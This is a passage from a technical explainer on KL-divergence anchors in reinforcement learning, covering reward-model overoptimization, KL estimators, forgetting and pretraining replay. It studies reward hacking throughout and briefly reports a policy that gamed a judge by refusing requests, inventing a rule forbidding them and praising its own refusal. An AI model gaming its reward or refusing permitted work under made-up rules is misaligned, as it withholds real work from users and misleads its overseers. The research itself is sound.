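The true value of r is unknown, so Liu and colleagues train policies with several values and keep the one with the best worst-case score. In glucose, this rule selected r = 0.9, and the policy's true reward was −48.2 thousand, compared with −79.7 thousand for the base policy in their runs. The policy trained with r = 0.8 scored −33.3 thousand, and every policy trained with r at 0.6 or below did worse than the base policy. The rule gave up some improvement but avoided the harmful settings. The choice in the tomato game is harder to interpret because the selected value, 0.4, had the highest true reward, but several others had better published worst-case scores. Those scores leave out states and actions that the base policy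 never visited, and the policy trained with r = 0.4 spent the least time in them.

In Liu and colleagues' runs, the original occupancy anchor earned more true reward than their new method in the traffic, tomato and chatbot tasks. In the pandemic simulator, the original scored −12.84, below the base policy's −12.01, while the new method scored −11.01.

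## Comparing runs at equal KL divergence

An anchored policy usually ends training closer to the reference policy than an unanchored one does. If it also exploits the reward less, that may be because it has moved less, and stopping the unanchored run early might have worked equally well. Experimenters can test this by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of each policy saved during training, at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. In the best-known experiment of this kind, a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement at any given divergence. A more recent experiment found an improvement at equal divergence when the anchor was moved during training.

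### An early-stopping example

Suppose an anchored run ends at a KL divergence of 10 nats with an exploit rate of 5%, and an equally long unanchored run ends at 40 nats with an exploit rate of 60%. The invented checkpoints below suggest that this difference of 55 percentage points does not measure how much exploitation the anchor prevented. True reward here is skill multiplied by the share of outputs that are not exploits.

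| Checkpoint | KL (nats) | Exploit rate | Skill with the loophole closed | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored | 5 | 2% | 50% | 49% |
| Unanchored | 10 | 6% | 60% | 56% |
| Unanchored | 20 | 25% | 60% | 45% |
| Unanchored, final | 40 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Anchored, final | 10 | 5% | 60% | 57% |

The unanchored run's exploit rate was only 6% when its KL divergence passed 10 nats. The anchor therefore accounts for 1 point of the 55-point gap in exploit rate at equal KL, and the other 54 points come from the unanchored policy moving further. The anchor's advantage in true reward also shrinks at equal KL, from 37 points to less than 1. Stopping the unanchored run at 10 nats would have achieved nearly all of the anchor's benefit.

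A full comparison requires plotting exploit rate, skill and true reward against the KL reached, with one curve per run. If the anchored and unanchored curves coincide, the anchor works by limiting how far the policy moves. Moya and colleagues point out that a KL penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction, so the curves may differ. If the anchored policy exploits less at the same KL, the anchor has also affected what kind of change training made.

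An anchor can suppress exploits even if it only limits how far the policy moves. In the example, it kept the policy out of the range where exploits became common. But early stopping would have done the same, and for a developer who cannot see the true reward, choosing β is as hard as choosing when to stop.

### The 2022 gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this comparison with models from the GPT-3 series. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored it with the gold model.

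As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the reinforcement learning runs:

gold score = d · (a − b log d)

The initial policy scores zero, and a and b are fitted constants. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at log d = a/b − 1. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, and lowering b to 0.35 moves it to 41 nats. Gao and colleagues found that a was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy let the policy move further before the gold score declined.

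Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the KL reached. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner, so the policy stopped at an earlier point on the same curve. They compare the effect to early stopping.

At the same KL, penalized policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones but no higher gold scores, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues treat this gap as a sign of how far a policy exploits its proxy, and by that measure the penalty made exploitation worse at equal KL.

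A likely reason is that a KL penalty discourages changes that don't raise the reward. Suppose a policy starts opening every answer with a greeting that the reference policy uses 1% of the time. This adds 4.6 nats of divergence without affecting the reward. An unanchored policy can drift this way without being penalized, whereas more of an anchored policy's divergence will consist of changes that raise the proxy score, including exploits. Two policies at 10 nats may therefore have been optimized by different amounts, so it helps to plot the results against proxy reward as well.

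Gao and colleagues warn that their finding about the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. They mostly used the defaults for PPO, their training algorithm. PPO discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version, which also slows its movement away from the initial policy. This restrained even the runs without an explicit penalty, and they did not know why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the penalty did. An anchor might help more with an algorithm that lacks this restraint.

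They also did not measure exploit rates or retained skill. They attribute the falling gold scores mainly to the proxy becoming unreliable on unfamiliar outputs. This is plausible, but their reinforcement learning curves alone cannot rule out forgetting.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar outcome in a later experiment, which trained policies against judge models that gave scores without reasoning first. According to a stronger judge, all the policies ended with severe reward hacking, and KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent it. The experiment compares coefficients rather than divergences, so it does not show whether the curves coincide.

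In the same study, one policy trained against a reasoning judge received steadily higher scores from the stronger judge by refusing requests, inventing a rule that forbade them, and then praising its own refusal. Its gold score plotted against KL would have looked like steady improvement, which is a reason to read some of the outputs behind any gold-score curve.

### Reference resets at equal KL

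Ackermann and colleagues found a case where the gold score did not depend on KL alone. They trained the language model Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts and scored the summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Some runs had a fixed reference policy and a β between 0.03 and 0.08. Others reset the reference policy to the current policy every 200 steps and had a β between 0.2 and 0.4. When they plotted gold score against KL from the initial policy, resets did better than every fixed β they tested.

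In theory, resets should be equivalent to a weaker fixed anchor. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so if every round runs to convergence, the policy after k rounds is:

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

This is the best policy for a fixed anchor of strength β/k, so five rounds at β = 0.3 should give the same policy as a fixed β of 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings after 1,200 training steps. The proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

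They also tested whether gradually loosening the anchor would have the same effect. They kept the original reference policy and lowered β to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds. This worked better than a fixed β but not as well as resets. Their explanation is that resets lead training to flatter regions of the reward, where small changes to the policy matter less and the proxy is more accurate. Consistent with this, the proxy's measured errors on the policy's own outputs decreased within each round as the reward became flatter.

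The result doesn't contradict the 2022 finding about ordinary anchors. The fixed coefficients that Ackermann and colleagues list for this experiment do not include zero, so the comparison shows that resets beat a fixed anchor but doesn't test whether a fixed anchor beats no anchor. It also shows that two policies at the same KL can differ considerably in quality. It is unknown whether the better policy exploited the proxy less or kept more skill, because the gold score combines both.

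### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO). These methods have a β and a reference policy, but they have no separate reward model and do not sample new answers during training.

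The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries, using three such methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As KL increased, the models' win rates rose and then fell. With weak anchors, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning described these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

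A rise and fall against KL is therefore weak evidence that a policy has searched for loopholes in a reward model, since the policy here had no reward model to search. Biases in the preference data, such as a preference for longer answers, may contribute to this pattern. But when Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length, the curve changed and the decline remained.

Their results also show why β is a poor basis for matching runs: IPO generally ended at a lower KL than the other two methods with the same β. These methods also have no unanchored version to compare with, because β multiplies the whole training signal and setting it to zero would stop the policy from learning.

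### Measuring the divergence

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, so experimenters can measure KL per token or for the whole answer. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL of a complete answer equals the expected sum of the KLs at each token. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a KL of 10 nats and a 250-token answer has 5. If an exploit changes the length of the answers, runs matched on the average per token would therefore differ in whole-answer KL. Whole-answer KL is the better figure to match because the theoretical predictions about exploits concern it.

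The estimate itself can be wrong. Many training libraries replace the simple average of log-ratios with another estimator, known as K3, which averages:

ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π

K3 is never negative and is correct on average, but it can be very inaccurate for a policy that almost always uses an exploit. Suppose the reference policy answers honestly 90% of the time and takes a shortcut 10% of the time, while the trained policy takes the shortcut 99.9% of the time. The true KL is 2.29 nats. With K3, each shortcut contributes 1.40 and each honest answer contributes 892. A batch of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no honest answer, in which case the K3 estimate is 1.40 nats and the simple estimate is 2.30. An experimenter using K3 would usually underestimate by a wide margin how far the exploiting policy had moved, and would match it with the wrong checkpoint.

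Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found this kind of problem in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The KL was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the simple estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16. The K3 formula, applied to whole reviews, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The average was too low because of numerical problems with very large ratios.

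Their own estimator computes the exact KL over all possible next tokens at each position in a sampled answer, instead of using only the token the model chose. This lowered the standard deviation to 0.11. It adds little computation because the model already calculates those probabilities to generate the answer.

The estimator also affects what the penalty does during training. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that subtracting the simple estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient. If the code instead adds that estimate to the loss and differentiates it, its gradient averages zero when the training samples come from the current policy, so the penalty in a run labelled "anchored" would not, on average, pull the policy toward the reference model.

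GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, which produces yet another penalty. Its gradient weights each sampled token by ρ, which turns an average over the trained policy's tokens into an average over the reference policy's. At each token, the penalty therefore acts like the forward KL, which is large when a policy stops doing something the reference policy often did. If a policy raises its use of an exploit from 0.1% to 50% at a single choice, the reverse KL is 2.76 nats, but the forward KL is only 0.69. This kind of anchor may be better at preserving old behaviour than at discouraging a new exploit. Gao and colleagues added their penalty to the reward, and Ackermann and colleagues added theirs to the loss, so they may not have tested the same kind of anchor.

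KL is also an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are used. Suppose a loophole works on 10% of prompts, and a policy that used to exploit it 0.1% of the time now always does so, with no change on the other prompts. Its KL is 6.9 nats where the loophole works and 0.69 nats overall. Another policy could have the same overall KL by moving 0.69 nats on every prompt without exploiting anything. Experimenters should measure all runs on the same held-out prompts and also report KL separately for the prompts where the loophole works.

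### Matching the runs

The simplest method is to save many checkpoints and interpolate between them. Checkpoints saved at regular intervals may be too far apart in KL late in training. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no penalty. A run that reaches 40 nats at step 400 would pass 10 nats at step 200 and 22.5 at step 300, so checkpoints saved every 100 steps would include only one between 10 and 40 nats.

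Repeated runs reach the same KL at different steps, so the experimenter should read off each run's exploit rate and skill at the chosen KL before averaging across runs. Averaging at equal steps would mix policies that have moved different distances from the reference policy.

Another method is to adjust β during training so that every anchored run stays near a target KL, and to stop the unanchored runs when they reach it. An anchored run may train for thousands of steps after reaching the target, and its exploit rate can change during that time even if its KL does not. The comparison should therefore include anchored checkpoints from soon after the run reaches the target and from the end of training.

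Small differences at equal KL are hard to establish. In the invented example, the exploit rates at 10 nats were 5% and 6%. With 1,000 outputs from each policy, that difference has a standard error of 1 point from sampling alone, and variation between training runs adds to it. Brown and colleagues compared two training algorithms over a range of KL coefficients and concluded that the differences between the algorithms' reward-against-KL curves were mostly noise. However, policies with similar rewards and divergences may still behave differently, since GPT-4o mini preferred one algorithm's outputs at every coefficient, though the test used only 32 prompts per task.

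The KL estimator used in training can also cause differences between runs. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with their estimator and 18 with the simple one, varying β from 0.01 to 0.1. Their estimator produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL. An experiment on anchoring should therefore use the same estimator in all its anchored runs.

### Best-of-n sampling

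Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It cannot cause forgetting because it leaves the network's weights unchanged. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores rose and then fell under best-of-n too, and this fall must come from selecting for the proxy's errors. This is some of the clearest evidence that a faulty proxy can do harm without any loss of skill.

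It would be useful to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal KL, since only one of them can cause forgetting. The divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last and can add changes unrelated to the reward. At 10 nats, best-of-n may already have selected heavily for the proxy's errors when reinforcement learning has barely begun to do so.

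A lower gold score under best-of-n at equal KL divergence would not show that reinforcement learning resists exploits better. Matching runs on proxy score works better, though not perfectly. The two methods looked much more alike when compared this way, but reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first and later reached a higher peak gold score.

### Forgetting also rises with KL

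A more basic limitation is that matching on KL may not separate skill retention from exploit suppression. *RL's Razor* found that forgetting also increases with KL, so an anchor that limits KL can reduce both forgetting and exploitation. If the curves of true reward against KL coincide, the experimenter still doesn't know whether the anchor prevented forgetting or exploitation.

In the invented example, the unanchored policy's true reward fell from 56% at 10 nats to 20% at 40 nats. If only its skill had changed, from 60% to 50%, the true reward would have been 47%. If only its exploit rate had changed, from 6% to 60%, the true reward would have been 24%. Most of the loss therefore came from exploits, and a comparison of true reward alone would not have shown this.

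Even when the curves differ, a lower exploit rate at equal KL could be an indirect effect of better skill retention. The evidence for suppression is stronger if the two policies also perform equally well with the loophole closed, at the matched KL and at the checkpoints leading up to it.

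## Forgetting measured where there is nothing to exploit

If an anchor helps when the reward has no loophole, the benefit must come from retained skill, better exploration or steadier training. Experiments on long games have found large benefits of this kind. In language models that learn from answers a program can check, removing the anchor usually changes little because these models forget little.

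### What a sound reward rules out

Nobody can be certain that a reward is sound, but the training reward offers a check. Training favours exploits because they raise the reward, so if an unanchored policy ends up earning less training reward than it did at the start, an exploit is an unlikely explanation. If it earns more than it did at the start but less than an anchored policy, the evidence is weaker, because the unanchored policy may have converged on a small exploit and stopped exploring.

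The retention hypothesis also leads to a more specific prediction than the exploration or stability hypotheses. The anchor should help most with skills that the policy had at the start but does not use early in training, and little with skills it practises from the first step.

### Near states and far states

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues) divides a task into near states, which the agent reaches easily from the start, and far states, which it reaches only after learning to get through the near ones. Learning to act in the near states changes weights that behaviour in the far states also depends on.

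In one of their toy problems, an agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. It earns 1 for each step in the correct direction and −1 for each step in the wrong one. It observes a number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its probability of stepping right is σ(w·o + b), where w and b are its only weights and σ converts any number into a probability.

Suppose we pretrain the agent only on the way back, until it steps left there 95% of the time. If c is 0.1, nearly all of this learning goes into b, which affects both trips equally. Training the agent to step right 95% of the time on the way out then raises b so much that the agent also steps right 94% of the time on the way back. If c is 1, the agent can use w to tell the trips apart, and the same training leaves its behavior on the way back intact. In the experiments, forgetting was worse when c was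 small. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent then took longer to reach the part it already knew.

### Kickstarting and cloning

Wołczyk and colleagues compared two penalties that use the same divergence on different states:

kickstarting: average of KL(π_ref ‖ π) over states the current policy visits

cloning: average of KL(π_ref ‖ π) over stored states from pretraining

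Kickstarting resembles the usual KL anchor, since it applies only in states the policy visits during training. But both penalties use the forward KL, so the results are better evidence about retaining old behaviour than about the reverse KL penalty common in language models.

Kickstarting fails when the near states are new. In the apple problem with c at 0.1, the reference policy has learned only to go left, so it also goes left on the way out, where the task requires going right. Kickstarting would penalize the agent for going right. Cloning on states from the return trip lets the agent learn the outward trip and penalizes it only if the return trip gets worse.

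### Three environments

The largest experiment used NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The reference policy, which had learned by imitating a rule-based bot, rarely got past the first level. Researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on the in-game score.

| NetHack agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5,218 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 |
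| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to important weights | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

The score is an imperfect reward, since expert players can finish the game with a low score. But plain fine-tuning cut the score to about an eighth of its starting value, so the agent was probably not gaming it. The score is not exactly the training reward, because training capped the reward for any single step. Kickstarting did well here because the reference policy was already competent in the early states.

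In the NetHack comparison, the researchers turned off the entropy bonus, a small reward for acting unpredictably, only in the runs with a retention method. Some of the gap between those runs and plain fine-tuning may come from the missing bonus. It cannot explain the differences among the three retention methods, whose scores range from 3,976 to 10,588.

In the other two environments, the reference policy had been trained only on the later part of the task. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, that part was Room 7 and the rooms after it, and the agents then had to play from Room 1. Cloning and plain fine-tuning performed about equally well for the first 20 million steps. Their performance diverged when the agents began to reach Room 7.

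In the robotic task, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a bolt and push another object around a wall, in that order. The reference policy could already do the last two. With cloning, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time, while plain fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch. Kickstarting failed completely in both environments.

The robotic reward originally had a loophole, which the researchers closed. The arm earned reward at every step and an episode ended on success, so a policy could have earned more by stopping just short of success. The researchers added a success bonus equal to 1.5 times the last step's reward for every step remaining. An arm that finishes at step 50 of 200 now receives a bonus of 225 times its last step's reward, compared with 150 times that reward for waiting at the same level until the end.

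They also changed the order of the stages. When the arm needed its known skills first, it did not forget them, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods or slightly better. This is strong evidence that cloning helped by retaining skills, because it should have helped in either order if its main effect had been to stabilize training.

### Starting agents in the far states

A low score on a whole game does not show which skill the agent has lost, because an agent that dies on the first level never gets to use the skills it needs later. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore tested the agent directly in the far states. In NetHack, they let the rule-based bot play until it first entered a chosen level, saved the game, and repeated this to collect 200 saves per level. At intervals during training, they loaded the saves and let the agent play from there.

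Both kickstarting and cloning consistently improved performance on level 4. On the Sokoban level, a puzzle in which the player pushes boulders into pits, cloning preserved the skill but kickstarting struggled to, even though the kickstarted agent had the best overall score. That agent did not reach Sokoban early in training, so its penalty did not cover the level.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers started agents in Room 7 and measured how often the agents collected something or left by a new exit. Under plain fine-tuning, the success rate fell considerably. It began to recover once the agent was reaching the room in normal play, but never returned to its original level. Cloning kept the success rate steady in Room 7 and limited the loss in two of three other starting rooms.

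The same method would suit language models trained with a loophole. An experimenter could give a policy the first half of a correct solution and see whether it can finish. Closing the loophole during evaluation removes the reason to exploit, but the policy still has to complete the early steps by itself.

### Minecraft and StarCraft

In the Minecraft experiment of *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, agents received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with more for later items. The unanchored agent stalled at early items. It received less reward than the anchored agent, whose reward reached 25, so it is unlikely to have found a high-reward exploit. The result does not rule out that the unanchored agent settled for low-reward items because it no longer tried anything else.

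Exploration is harder to separate from retention here because Baker and colleagues added the KL loss so that latent skills could keep improving exploration. They could test for forgetting by giving the stalled agent planks and a crafting table and checking whether it still makes a wooden pickaxe as often as the pretrained model does.

An anchor can also retain only the skills the starting model has. When training started from the general pretrained model instead of one further trained on early-game videos, the anchored agent learned to craft furnaces but never to smelt iron. The researchers think the pretrained model was too unlikely to smelt iron even with the right materials.

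AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent that Vinyals and colleagues presented in 2019, learned first from human games and then from play against other agents. In the second stage, a KL penalty discouraged it from departing from the human-trained policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) quotes the penalty's stated purpose, to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that the agent reached the game's Grandmaster level only when training started from human demonstrations. That result concerns the starting point, and an agent can start from human play without a KL penalty.

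A reward for winning can still be exploitable, because winning depends on the opponents. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes AlphaStar's training league, which included agents trained to find the main agent's weaknesses. A policy could still learn a strategy that beats the league but fails against people, and an anchor to human play might discourage it. An ablation could detect this by testing policies trained with and without the anchor against opponents from outside the league. It should also separately test the skills learned from human games.

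*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, a 2021 paper on a much smaller StarCraft II project, reports that one of its three agents developed the most unusual strategy, presumably because it had no KL penalty. An unusual strategy that beats the game's built-in opponents may exploit their weaknesses or may simply be good play, and it is impossible to tell which from the win rate alone.

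### Language models with checkable answers

*RL's Razor* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. Accuracy on each new task rose while results on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, so a KL anchor would have had little forgetting to prevent. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but lowered the benchmark results much more.

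To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal took a small network that had learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing, and trained it further on the digits alone. A quadratic curve in the forward KL, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The reverse KL explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

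These runs varied the training method and its settings but not β, so they do not directly show that an anchor reduces forgetting. The closest evidence is an experiment with the digits, in which supervised training on the correct labels calculated to require the smallest KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that the size of the KL matters, not just the choice of algorithm.

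Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) varied the anchor in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured accuracy on the other tasks, as well as on mathematics problems and two safety tests. Training with β = 0.05 and with β = 0 gave similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

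An anchor had the most room to help in that exception, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost an average of 3.4 points on other tasks after reinforcement learning on instruction following. In the other five combinations of task and larger model, the loss was 0.2 points or less. But the instruction-following reward may also be the easiest of the three to exploit, because it checks things like length and format rather than the quality of the answer, so the exception cannot be counted as evidence about retention alone.

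Chen and colleagues attribute the low rate of forgetting to on-policy data, which is training data the model has just produced itself. When they generated fresh training data at the start of each epoch, supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting. The link between KL and forgetting reported in *RL's Razor* did not always hold in their experiments.

On-policy data doesn't always prevent forgetting, though. The NetHack agent also trained on its own recent play, and plain fine-tuning still ruined it. One likely difference is the length and structure of the task. A language model sees the full range of training prompts from the start, whereas the NetHack agent spent a long time on the first level before it could practise anything else. Language models acting as agents on long tasks may be closer to the NetHack case.

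In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mathematics with solutions in several formats, then trained them with reinforcement learning on school problems, using a pass/fail check of the answer. Their 150-million-parameter models performed much the same with β = 0 as with β = 0.001. This comparison provides little evidence about anchoring, because a KL coefficient of 0.001 is as negligible here as in the LeetCode runs.

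With a coefficient of 0.01, single-attempt accuracy was about the same, but the model kept producing some solutions in a second format. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts also stayed stable, while at 0.001 it fell slightly by the end of training. An anchor can therefore preserve variety that single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure, even when the reward is sound.

This benefit depended on the algorithm. With PPO, which subtracted the penalty from the reward, the stronger anchor preserved the second format. With GRPO, which put the K3 estimate in the loss, the model converged on one format, although GRPO's form of the penalty seems better suited to preserving old behaviour. However, the same coefficient may not give the penalty the same strength in both algorithms.

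### When the anchor prevents a collapse

The "alignment tax" is the loss of abilities a language model suffers when trained on human preferences. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured it in a 3-billion-parameter model on question answering, reading comprehension and translation. They trained with PPO at KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger coefficients partly reduced the losses, but averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave a much better trade-off between reward and retained ability.

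The reward in this sweep was a learned model, so there was still something the policy could exploit. Some of the apparent forgetting could also be a change of style. The reading tests score how closely an answer's wording matches the expected answer, so a policy that has learned to write long, friendly replies could lose points even if it understands the passage as well as before.

Lin and colleagues have no run at β = 0 for comparison, because training became unstable. Between 0.05 and 0.3, smaller values of β led to higher final rewards. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward, a pattern they saw across more than 20 runs. Collapsing models suddenly began refusing to answer or leaving sentences unfinished, and their reward dropped, whereas an exploit would have raised it. At or just before the collapse, errors rose sharply in the critic, a second network that predicts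 future reward and guides the updates.

In that setting, an anchor would help mostly by keeping training stable. Someone who looked only at the final benchmark scores would see a broken model without the anchor and a working one with it, and could easily mistake the difference for skill retention. Recording the training reward and the critic's error would help prevent this, as would trying a lower learning rate in the unanchored run.

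### Lost skills and unused skills

A policy that fails a test may have lost the skill or may have stopped using it. The Sokoban result could reflect either, because solving the puzzle brings no immediate reward. An agent placed on that level might ignore the boulders even if it still had the skill to move them.

More training on a sound reward can show whether a skill survived or was lost, as it could for the policies that collapsed in the simulators. In this relearning test, the experimenter briefly trains a copy of the policy on the old task and compares its progress with that of a model that never had the skill. Suppose a policy's success rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. If 50 training steps raise it to 58% but raise the comparison model only from 20% to 25%, most of the skill had survived. If both reach 25%, the skill was probably lost.

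Wołczyk and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in the robotic task. Their measure, forward transfer, is:

(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A is the fine-tuned agent's success rate on a known task, averaged over the whole training run, and A₀ is the same average for an agent trained from scratch. A value of 0 means that pretraining gave no advantage, and 1 means that the agent succeeded throughout. They varied how many new tasks came before the known ones. These are the values for pushing an object around a wall:

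| New tasks first | Plain fine-tuning | Penalty on changes to important weights | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

After four new tasks, the plainly fine-tuned agent had no advantage over one that had never learned to push the object, which suggests that it had lost the skill. In the main version of the task, the relearned policy also gave the original policy's actions a lower probability than before, so it had apparently found a new solution instead of recovering the old one.

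This measure isolates relearning less well than a separate relearning test would, because it averages over the whole run, so slow progress on the new tasks could hide quick relearning of the old one. The intervals for plain fine-tuning are also wide, from −0.19 to 0.43 with one new task.

The result also depended on the network. In three-layer networks, performance on the known tasks still fell to zero early in training but recovered relatively quickly. Two agents can therefore both score zero on a skill even though one has kept much more of it.

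Lost abilities may come back easily in language models too. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a little retraining revived forgotten behaviour, and another in which a carefully chosen prompt was enough to revive it.

The comparison is harder to make for a language model, because a network trained from scratch could not attempt the task at all. One substitute baseline is a similar skill that the reference policy never had, starting from the same success rate. Retraining with reinforcement learning can also make a surviving skill look lost, because a policy that almost never solves the old problems has almost no successes to learn from. Using a few supervised examples avoids this problem, provided that the comparison model receives the same ones.

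The test would be especially useful after training with a loophole. Egashira and colleagues' policy that learned to write "python" could solve hardly any arithmetic problems afterwards. Giving it a few worked examples and then retraining it briefly with the perfect checker would show whether it had lost its arithmetic skill or only stopped using it.

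## Pretraining replay as a control arm

Pretraining replay mixes text from a model's original training data into reinforcement learning, so that the model keeps practising what it could already do. Unlike a KL anchor, it doesn't directly penalise new exploits. A run with replay and no anchor can show how much retaining skills alone reduces exploitation. If a model trained with the anchor is equally skilled but exploits less, the difference is evidence that the anchor also suppresses exploits. OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments of 2022 came close to this comparison but did not measure exploits. Nobody appears to have run the comparison with a planted loophole.

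### The objective with replay

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, to maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ E[log π(x)]

The first two terms are the usual anchored objective. In the third, x is a piece of pretraining text, log π(x) is its log-probability under the policy, and γ is the weight on replay. For each batch, the training code computes one gradient from the reward and another from the pretraining text, multiplies the second by γ and adds the two. The final models used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, with eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode. This doubled the training time. With four examples per episode, the models often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on.

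Replay is also a KL penalty of a kind. If D is the distribution of the replayed text, then:

E[log π(x)] = −KL(D ‖ π) − H(D)

H(D) is the entropy of the text, which the policy can't change, so raising the first quantity lowers the forward KL from the text to the policy. Replay is useful as a control because it applies this penalty to web pages and books, whereas an anchor acts on the training prompts, where the exploit happens. Cloning in the game experiments similarly acted on stored states. A policy could exploit every training prompt without increasing the replay penalty, as long as it still predicted ordinary text as well as before.

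### The InstructGPT ablations

Without replay, InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's abilities even though it had an anchor. These are scores on SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions that require reasoning over a paragraph) and French-to-English translation, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | Model size | GPT-3 | Anchor only | Anchor and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1.3B | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
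| SQuAD | 175B | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 1.3B | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP | 175B | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | 1.3B | 31.4 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| Translation | 175B | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues then varied γ in the 1.3B model. Performance on SQuAD and DROP recovered when γ was 20 or higher. Larger values lowered the reward on validation prompts, but human ratings of the answers hardly depended on the exact value.

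OpenAI also tried to recover the same skills with the KL penalty alone. It set γ to zero, used GPT-3 itself as the reference policy and raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times the default. SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the validation reward fell substantially. Using the policy from the start of reinforcement learning as the reference gave similar results. The penalty probably failed to restore these skills fully because it covered only the kinds of prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, few of which look like SQuAD questions.

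Even with pretraining replay, human ratings depended on the KL coefficient β. They were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

Replay and the anchor each had an effect that the other could not produce. Calling replay's effect retention and the anchor's suppression is a tentative interpretation.

### Other reasons the unanchored model did badly

The first function's label is probably right, but the second label is much less certain because nobody defined an exploit or counted how often the models used one. Poor ratings at β = 0 could mean the policy had learned to fool the reward model, but there are at least two other explanations.

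Training may have become unstable at β = 0. Lin and colleagues saw models collapse when β was too low, and Ouyang and colleagues found that without replay, every 1.3B and 6B run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. Runs with replay were less sensitive to the learning rate, but that does not show they were stable at β = 0. The proxy reward at β = 0 would help tell a collapse from an exploit.

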